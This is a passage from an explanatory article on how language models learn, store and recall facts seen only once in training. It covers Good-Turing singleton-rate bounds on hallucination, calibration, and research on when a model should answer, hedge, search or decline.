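A model would probably learn more from ten paraphrases of the newsletter than from ten repeats of the same text. In the experiment with the invented passages, Chang and colleagues found that identical repeats produced bigger jumps in log-probability than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, so both groups ended up at about the same level. Paraphrasing also nearly closed the gap between copied sentences and reworded ones. Identical repeats widen that gap, which can push a model towards reciting the passage word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model must be trained on a fact in several forms before it can use it flexibly, and that as few as five can be enough.

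A more recent experiment found a much larger difference. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open-weight Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats, while others trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

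Models trained on repeated statements of a fact and models trained on varied examples could both usually state the fact afterwards, but the first group often couldn't use it. When asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model in that group might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C but fail to conclude that the container would melt. The researchers graded answers twice, once accepting any answer that included the fact and once requiring the right conclusion. The two scores differed by 26 to 28 percentage points after repeated statements, and by only 3 or 4 after varied examples. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

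Varied examples also helped the model retain older facts. The researchers taught a model 20 facts in turn, then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly if it had trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. In a separate test, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference.

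The researchers fine-tuned the model on a few facts, most of which contradicted what it already knew, and pretraining on a web-sized corpus may work differently. They also note that repeating one sentence changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the change may explain some of the forgetting. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants the model to learn a single-source fact, such as the footbridge's opening year, would do better to train on several rewordings of the article than on the same article several times. The rewordings would carry over any mistake in the original.

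### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model that answers questions about a fact incorrectly may still retain some of what it learned about that fact. O'Neill and colleagues tested for this in the models they had taught 20 facts. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements got every question about an earlier fact wrong but still gave a sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had before being taught it. In the median case, the model had kept 69% of the original gain in log-probability, measured in much the same way as retainability. About 69% of the wrong answers gave the most recently taught fact instead.

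In the earlier footbridge example, training raised the probability of "1958" from 1% to 4%. Keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at about 2.6%, above where it started but possibly still below the probability of another year. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a user could get the model to produce the right year. The researchers tracked only one sentence per fact and didn't show that the models could recover any of the forgotten facts.

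In their tests on Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the passage leading up to it, got more than half of its gradable answers right in eight attempts. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to meet the same standard on four separate questions without the passage. The researchers graded more than 4 million responses.

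The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they had to answer straight away. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights hadn't stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

The study shows that recall suffers more than storage when a fact is less popular, but it doesn't show that large models store nearly everything they train on once. The researchers describe Wikipedia's facts as relatively prominent, and they called a fact "rare" if its page was among the least-visited fifth. They didn't count how many training documents stated each fact. A model may not have stored a fact from a county newsletter at all.

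#### Questions in reverse order

The newsletter's sentence begins with the footbridge and ends with its builder. A model that can answer "Who built the footbridge at Pell Creek?" may fail on "What did Orrin Haskett build?" Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. It could be especially troublesome for single-source facts, because no other document in the training data states the fact in the reverse order, though the newsletter itself might in another sentence.

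Calderon and colleagues found that, on facts the models had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% in reverse. But when the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The models had apparently stored the link between the two names but had trouble producing the answer unaided. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference. This result concerns only how the tester phrases the question, so varied wording in training can still matter.

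#### Thinking before answering

Many models can generate intermediate reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Thinking helps even with questions that need no reasoning, such as where a band played its first concert. Calderon and colleagues found that it let models designed for thinking recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. With thinking, the strongest models failed on only 11–12% of all the facts.

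Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least visited pages and by 11.3 points for facts from the most visited. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from about 9 points to 2.

The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. It helped with only 5–20% of the facts that the models didn't seem to have stored, and in those cases the model may have worked the answer out from other facts or guessed well. Models designed for thinking also gave the correct answer more consistently when they used it. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking simply makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right.

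### What a tester can infer from one wrong answer

If a model wrongly gives 1962 as the year the footbridge opened, the tester knows only that it failed once, on that question and under those conditions. The training data may not have contained the newsletter that gave the correct year. If it did, the model may have learned too little from it, lost what it had learned as training continued, or stored the year without being able to recall it. The model might also answer correctly on the next attempt, since chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. Further tests can narrow down these explanations, but none can establish for certain which is correct.

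| Further test | If the model gives 1958 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question eight times | The first answer may have been bad luck, especially if most of the others are right. | The model can't reliably recall the year when asked this way. |
| Let the model think first | It may have recalled the year, or worked it out from other facts. | The year may still be stored. |
| Supply the article up to the year, without thinking | The model has probably stored the year, unless the article gives it away. | Storage looks less likely, but a weak trace could remain. |
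| Offer four plausible years | It may recognize the right one, although one guess in four would succeed. | The model may know nothing useful about the date. |

The tester should also ask about the builder in both directions, using "Who built the footbridge at Pell Creek?" and "What did Orrin Haskett build?" A model that has learned the fact can still answer only one of these correctly.

Right answers also need checking, because a model can guess them. When Gaber and colleagues tested invented facts about people with common names, a model that had never trained on those facts scored about 60% on four-choice questions. They suspect that real people with the same names, or flaws in the questions, made the answers easier to guess. A tester could make up a second footbridge, write a similar article about it, and see how often the model gives 1958 for that one. If the model gives 1958 equally often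 for both bridges, its answer about Pell Creek is probably a guess.

A batch of questions is more informative than a single one. With 200 facts from the same newsletter and 200 invented facts of the same kind, a tester could see whether the model does better on the real ones, even if it gets most of them wrong. A better score on the real facts would be evidence that the model had learned something from the newsletter, or from another document the tester had missed, but it wouldn't settle whether the model had learned any particular fact. The batch would also give a better estimate of how often the model guesses than one question could. Theorists estimate this frequency from the singleton rate.

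The most direct evidence comes from comparing saved copies of the model from just before and just after it trained on the newsletter. If the log-probability of "1958" jumps between the two copies and that of the invented footbridge's year doesn't, the model picked up something from the article. Later copies can show how much of the gain remains. This test requires the saved copies and a record of the order in which the model trained on its data. OLMo's developers publish both, but outside testers have neither for most commercial models. After many wrong answers, an outside tester can report that the model doesn't give the year under the conditions tried, but not that the model never learned it.

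## Estimating how often a model will guess

Testing a finished model shows how often it guesses. Anyone who can count the facts in the training data can also make a rough estimate beforehand, because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear at all, and models often guess at those missing facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, even though it was told to reply only if it knew.

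### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised the estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in a 1953 paper on the frequencies of species. Suppose a training set contains ten examples, each giving the opening year of a bridge in Tenney County.

| Bridge | Examples that give its opening year |
|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 5 |
| Station Road | 2 |
| Pell Creek | 1 |
| Otter Run | 1 |
| Quarry Ford | 1 |

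Three of the five bridges appear only once. Dividing three by the number of examples (ten), rather than the number of bridges, gives a singleton rate of 0.3. This is also the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, so there is an estimated 30% chance that the next example will give the date of a bridge that isn't in the table.

We can see why this works by hiding one example at a time and checking whether the other nine include a date for the same bridge. They do if the hidden example is about Mill Lane or Station Road, but not if it is about Pell Creek, Otter Run or Quarry Ford. So in three cases out of ten, the hidden example would be new to someone who had read only the other nine.

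The general argument is short. Let p be the probability that any given example is about a particular bridge. The chance that the first F examples all miss that bridge and the next one is about it is p(1 − p)^F. The chance that the bridge appears exactly once in F + 1 examples is F + 1 times as large, because the single appearance can come at any position. Adding up over all the bridges gives an identity that appears in *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting:

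E[K₁] / (F + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)^F

K₁ is the number of bridges that appear exactly once in F + 1 examples, and E means the average over all training sets that could be drawn at random. The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after F examples. Strictly, ten examples give an estimate of the missing mass after nine, but the difference hardly matters in a large corpus. The estimate is unreliable for small samples, and after a single example it is always 100%.

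### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to show that a model can produce falsehoods even if every training document is true. In the paper's simplified setting, the model writes statements without a prompt, and each training document contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule predicts them. One of the paper's examples is that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never encountered.

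A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability in total as they have in the source of its training data. The Good-Turing estimate shows roughly how much that is. But the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, since there are countless plausible lunches and the woman ate only one. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability over the choice of training data,

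hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training documents, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by n, the number of documents. The last two terms of the formula are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the corpus is large. If half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

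A web-sized corpus may still contain many monofacts. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates, and that public meeting notes contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Academic paper titles, however, appear repeatedly in CVs and indexes, so the theory gives no reason for a model to invent titles, yet models have often done so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity could be one cause.

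### The singleton-rate theorem

The 2024 result leaves out questions and the option of answering "I don't know", both of which matter to anyone using a chatbot. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work on DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays, includes both by comparing the task of giving answers with the easier task of judging them.

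They call the judging task the Is-It-Valid problem. The test mixes true answers and random false ones in equal parts, and a classifier has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For birthdays, ignoring leap years, the threshold is 1/364, just above the 1/365 that a model with no idea would give every date. Kalai and colleagues prove that

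err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − max|V| / min|E| − δ

Here err is how often the model gives wrong answers, and err_IIV is how often it mislabels answers in the test. V is the set of valid responses to a question, E is the set of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 has two sources. A false answer above the threshold adds at least twice as much to err as to err_IIV, because false answers make up only half of the test. A true answer below the threshold raises err indirectly. A calibrated model has to give answers below the threshold as much total probability as they have in the training source, and if that probability doesn't go to the true answer, nearly all of it goes to false ones.

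The theorem about single appearances applies this result to arbitrary facts. Each question has a list of possible answers, and chance alone picks the right one, independently of every other question. If the training data never answer a question, the model can label its possible answers no better than by tossing a coin. It mislabels half of them, and doubling that half gives an error rate close to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Kalai and colleagues show that, with at least 99% probability,

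err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question drawn from the same source as its training data.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The 2 counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".
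- δ compares how often two kinds of answers score above the threshold: the model's own answers, and answers from the training source. It is the difference between those two frequencies.

For birthdays, min|E| is 364. If the singleton rate is 0.2, the bound depends on N as follows.

| N | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | Below zero, so it gives no information |
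| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.189 − δ |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The actual bound is below 20% and approaches it only when N is large and δ is small. The bound for a million examples is much lower mostly because the proof makes cautious allowances. At that size, the singleton rate is within about 0.011 of the true missing mass, with 99% probability.

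The theorem doesn't predict errors about the capitals of countries. The training data repeat nearly all of these facts many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the lower bound is too low to be useful. The singleton rate is high for dates of birth and death that appear only in an obituary and for details in the notes of a town meeting.

### Which questions the errors fall on

The theorem does not claim that models misremember the facts they encounter once, though the wording of some papers makes it easy to read it that way. Kalai and colleagues write in their abstract that facts without repeated support, "such as one-off details", lead to unavoidable errors. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) describe monofacts as the facts "most vulnerable to hallucination".

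The singleton rate is in the formula only because it estimates how often a question will be one that the training data never answered. The errors that the theorem guarantees are on those questions, so a model can memorize every fact that appears once in its training data and still make all of these errors.

A matching upper bound shows this. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the proof constructs an ideal learner that memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that appear once. Faced with a question the data never answered, it says "I don't know" as often as the training source would. Otherwise it picks one of the possible answers at random. This learner is perfectly calibrated, so δ = 0, and with 99% probability

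err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

With a singleton rate of 0.2 and a billion birthday examples, the upper bound on the ideal learner's error rate is about 0.200, and the theorem's lower bound is 0.189. The ideal learner therefore makes few errors beyond that minimum, and none are about facts it was taught.

With the ten bridge examples, this learner would always date the Pell Creek bridge correctly and would guess only about bridges missing from the table. Hiding examples also lets us estimate how often a question will concern a fact seen once. If the hidden example is one of the two about Station Road, the other nine date that bridge exactly once. The share of examples about facts seen twice is therefore an estimate of how often facts seen once will come up (20% of the time here), and the share about facts seen once is an estimate of how often unseen facts will come up (30%).

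Real models fail to recall many single-source facts, and those failures add to the errors the theorem predicts. If a model has forgotten the opening year of the Pell Creek bridge, it has one more question to guess at than the ideal learner. The singleton rate describes a whole class of questions, so it can't show whether the model's answer about one bridge is a guess.

### How well the assumptions hold

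Calibration matters most, because the bound subtracts δ in full. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. They multiply the probabilities of all the answers above the threshold by the same factor, rescale so that the total is still 1, and show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. If δ were large, training could reduce the loss just by raising or lowering those probabilities together, so a well-trained model should already reflect that adjustment. Because post-training tends to worsen calibration, the theorem applies most directly to pretrained models rather than to finished chatbots.

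The theorem also assumes error-free training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when the data contain errors. This assumption matters especially for a fact with only one source, because the framework treats anything that could appear in the training data as fact. If the newsletter misprinted the footbridge's year, a model that repeated the misprint would count as correct.

Few real facts are completely arbitrary, so some of a model's guesses about things it has never read will be right. Uzunoglu and colleagues extended the theory to cover this by including a set of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. For every false statement a model produces from this set, it should produce on average between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) new true ones. If α and β are both 1/2, it should average one new true statement for each false one.

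They tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different monofact rates. The correct outputs were from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on more monofacts produced more of these correct outputs, although the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A high singleton rate can therefore go with more correct guesses as well as more false ones, if the subject has patterns to learn. There are probably very few patterns that would help a model guess the name of the carpenter who built a footbridge.

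The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are more ways. According to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the number that appear once, so the result is an upper bound on how much is new. An auditor who counted exact sentences would treat "The bridge opened in 1958" and "It dates from 1958" as two singletons, though both state the same fact.

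Copies make the Good-Turing estimate too low, because it assumes that training examples are independent draws from one source. If a developer adds machine-made rewrites of every newsletter article, the singleton rate for the newsletter falls to zero. The missing mass stays the same, because the rewrites add no new facts. A useful count would treat each article and its rewrites as one example, which requires knowing where each document came from.

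Finally, the theorem assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and note that error rates may be higher when it doesn't hold. People may well ask chatbots about the obscure facts that few documents mention.

### Experiments with controlled data

Miao and Kearns tested the 2024 bound on models whose training data they could control completely. The first were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before. They trained these on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. As it increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts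 miscalibration, which also rose with the monofact rate.

They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns next made the models less calibrated on purpose by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, with a monofact rate of about 28%, this cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repeats, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination remained high.

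They argue that this challenges the common practice of removing all duplicates, which developers do partly to reduce copying. They reason that a model trained on some repeated examples becomes overconfident about those facts and states them more often, so it makes uncertain statements less often. If they are right, removing every duplicate could increase hallucination.

The evidence for this is limited. The same late repeats increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which resemble today's chatbots more closely than T5 does, and early repeats reduced it by only 8–10%. Hallucination was also measured as false statements in text that the models wrote freely. A model can lower that rate by writing more often about the facts it knows best, which wouldn't help a user who asks about Pell Creek. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

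When the ideal learner in the upper bound doesn't know an answer, it spreads its guesses evenly, but real models may not. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies with six details each, including a birth date and a university. The models first learned how common each value was, such as which universities had the most graduates. Their performance then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. After that, they began to learn which details belonged to which person.

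As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who weren't in their training data. Such a model is miscalibrated, which weakens the theorem's lower bound, but it doesn't make fewer mistakes. If nothing in the data indicates someone's birthday, a guessed date is wrong 364 times in 365, however confident the model is. A confident guess is also harder to recognize as a guess, because its probability is similar to that of a remembered fact. These were small models trained on synthetic text, so the result shows that learning facts can produce overconfidence, but not how strong the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

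### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that making a model less calibrated is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that aren't in its training data. In this framework, a model can't hallucinate without innovating, because everything in the training data counts as true. They prove that, in almost all cases, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

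Let K be the largest number of statements that could be true, and |U| the number of statements that don't appear in the training data. If these unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, a model that gives any probability to an unseen statement has some chance of hallucinating. Das and Srivastava also bound the share of the model's unseen statements that are false. If K/|U| is one in a million, that share is at least 99.99% with 99% probability.

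This bound doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Kalai and Vempala had a version that weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule that out without the extra assumption Kalai and Vempala needed about how probable unseen facts are. More data can still help by covering more questions, but it doesn't make the remaining guesses any safer.

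The result depends heavily on how one counts statements. Das and Srivastava suggest treating each sequence of words as a statement, which would make an accurate paraphrase of the newsletter an innovation. Their main experiment used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that weren't in the training data closely tracked the share that judges said couldn't be reviews. Whether a text reads like a review is very different from whether a date is right. Das and Srivastava also say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

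### Whether hallucination is inevitable

None of these results makes hallucination inevitable. In a summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain. The paper gives the trivial example of a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala likewise caution that their bound does not prove hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while worsening calibration.

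Suppose a model abstained on every question not answered in its training data and got all the others right. Its error rate would be zero, so the theorem requires δ to be at least 0.189 in the example with a billion birthdays. The model would say "I don't know" far more often than its training source does. This is miscalibration in the technical sense, but most users would probably prefer it to an invented date.

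The harder problem is abstaining on the right questions, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates either.

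## Choosing between answering, hedging, searching and declining

A model that is uncertain when the footbridge at Pell Creek opened can give a year, give a rough date, search for the answer, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. Weighing these factors requires an estimate of the model's confidence, and these estimates are least reliable for obscure facts.

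### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and declining earns zero, then answering with probability p of being correct has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t = L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only above a threshold t should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and students knew the rule when they decided whether to guess.

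Say the model is 60% confident that the footbridge opened in 1958. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, so answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, and the model should answer. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. Answering then earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should decline. (The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

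No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Someone chatting about local history might welcome a guess at the bridge's age, but someone about to engrave it on a plaque would not. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers, so the ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

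### Rough dates and searches

A model can also give a vaguer answer, such as "in the 1950s", or search before it answers. The average scores below assume that the model is 90% confident of the decade, and that the right decade is worth half as much to the user as the right year. They also assume that a search finds the newsletter half the time, and that each search subtracts 0.1 points for the time and money it takes. If the search succeeds, the model gives the newsletter's year. Otherwise it uses the best of the other options.

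| Cost of an error | "1958" | "In the 1950s" | "I don't know" | Search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (t = 0) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | −3.00 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.40 |

Without a search, the model should name the year if errors carry no penalty, name the decade if the penalty is 1 or 3 points, and decline if it is 9. Searching scores higher than all three in every row, but only if the newsletter is reasonably easy to find. If a search succeeded only one time in ten, searching would never score highest.

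A model that can search still needs a confidence threshold for answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a test that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search fails. A model may also never start a search if it overestimates the chance that its answer is already right.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong answers when the company asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. A program comparing those answers would have flagged them as unreliable without knowing the right title.

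Suppose a model correctly dates the footbridge to 1958 in 60% of its attempts, but to 1955 in 20% and to 1962 in 20%. Two attempts will both give 1958 in 36% of cases and the same wrong year in 8%. If the model answers only when the two attempts agree, 82% of its answers are therefore correct, up from 60%. However, in 24% of cases it declines even though its first attempt was correct.

Kalai and colleagues tested this method on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

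| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two thirds of the other models' errors, but it also removed some correct answers from every model. Of the answers that passed, between 13% (Gemini) and 37% (Claude) were still wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

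Repeated mistakes are a particular danger with rare facts. If a model guesses a birthday evenly across the 365 days of the year, two guesses will match only once in 365 pairs. But guesses can also be overconfident, as Zucchet and colleagues found in small models. If a model answers 1962 in 90% of its attempts, two answers will both give that year 81% of the time, whether or not the model learned it from a document.

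### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also train a model to assess itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two methods. In one, they showed a model an answer it had produced and recorded the probability it assigned to that answer being true. In the other, they trained the model to predict in advance whether it would answer a question correctly.

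The trained predictions generalized only partly to new kinds of questions, where they were less well calibrated. This is a drawback for single-source facts, because a developer is unlikely to have trained the predictor on questions about county newsletters. However, the model's confidence rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source material, which is the behavior needed after a successful search.

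Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made self-assessment part of reinforcement learning. Their models gave an answer together with a stated confidence q, and received the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term makes honesty the best policy. If a model is right 60% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.6 costs it 0.24 on average, while claiming certainty costs it 0.40. This training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions that the models hadn't trained on.

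Self-assessment may still do worse on single-source facts. A predictor can learn that the model usually does well on national capitals and badly on village carpenters, but it is much harder to learn which of a thousand village carpenters the model can answer questions about. The internal signal of how often a name appeared in training is also weakest for rare names, as the OLMo experiments showed.

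### When a familiar name sets off an invented detail

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. They asked models about sports players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

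Some features in the models were active mainly on known names and others mainly on unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" features, a chat model declined to answer questions about known names. When they strengthened the "known" features, it invented details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found these features in the pretrained model, before it was trained to chat, so post-training seems to have put an existing distinction to a new use.

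*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it answers or declines. A group of features favours declining by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress that group, and the model answers. The model said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up.

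The mechanism can fail when a model knows a name but not the detail requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. This probably happened because the familiar name switched off the tendency to decline, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

Single-source facts about famous people could easily lead to this failure. Suppose the Tenney County newsletter had also reported that a world-famous architect once spent a night at Pell Creek. A model would recognize the architect's name from thousands of documents, and might make up the date of the visit instead of declining to answer. With Orrin Haskett, the opposite risk is that the model has learned that the footbridge opened in 1958 but declines to answer because it doesn't recognize his name.

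Name recognition is therefore a better guide to whether a model knows something about a person than to whether it knows a particular fact. The experiments also provide little evidence about borderline names, because Ferrando and colleagues left out names for which the model got exactly one fact right. The name of a carpenter known only for a footbridge might well be one of these.

### How training rewards guessing

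A model may have a useful estimate of its own confidence and still guess if its training rewarded guessing. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as declining, so a model expects a higher score from answering whenever its confidence is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" may still earn only 3 or 4 points there because it is unhelpful, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

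On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini (20.6% versus 16.0%) but far more incorrectly (76.8% versus 20.8%). Ranking the two by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know can also encourage it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs, some of which contained facts that were new to it. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it learned them, it hallucinated more on questions about facts it had known before. The unfamiliar examples may have taught the model to state things it had no basis for.

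The experiment used a model from before 2024 and a narrow form of fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may be different today. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't try to fix a gap by fine-tuning on the newsletter's facts in question-and-answer form alone. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, as did replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". With those replacements, the model answered fewer questions but got a larger share of them right.

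That replacement is the simplest form of abstention training. The developer tests which questions the model can answer, then trains it to answer those and decline the rest. The labels have to match what that model can answer. If a larger model can recall the footbridge's year and a smaller one can't, training both to decline the question would teach the smaller one to be honest but the larger one to withhold a fact.

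### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which evaluators tell models how they will grade each question. An evaluator might state in a question that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. The model can then decline to answer when its confidence is below 75%. If wrong answers lose no points, it can guess freely.

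If a test penalizes errors but its instructions don't state the penalty, a model has to infer how heavily errors count. A cautious model will then do poorly on tests that reward guessing, as will a bold one on tests with a steep penalty. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can in principle do best on all of these tests. For example, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% when the instructions told it to make its best guess, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored with the same instructions.

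Open rubrics also change which methods look worthwhile. The check for agreement between two answers lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy, as the table above shows. When the rubric was stated, the check raised all four models' average scores at every penalty tested. For example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. The comparison is less direct at zero penalty, because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed.

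In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, without the agreement check, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. This means they were strongly overconfident about the questions they chose to answer.

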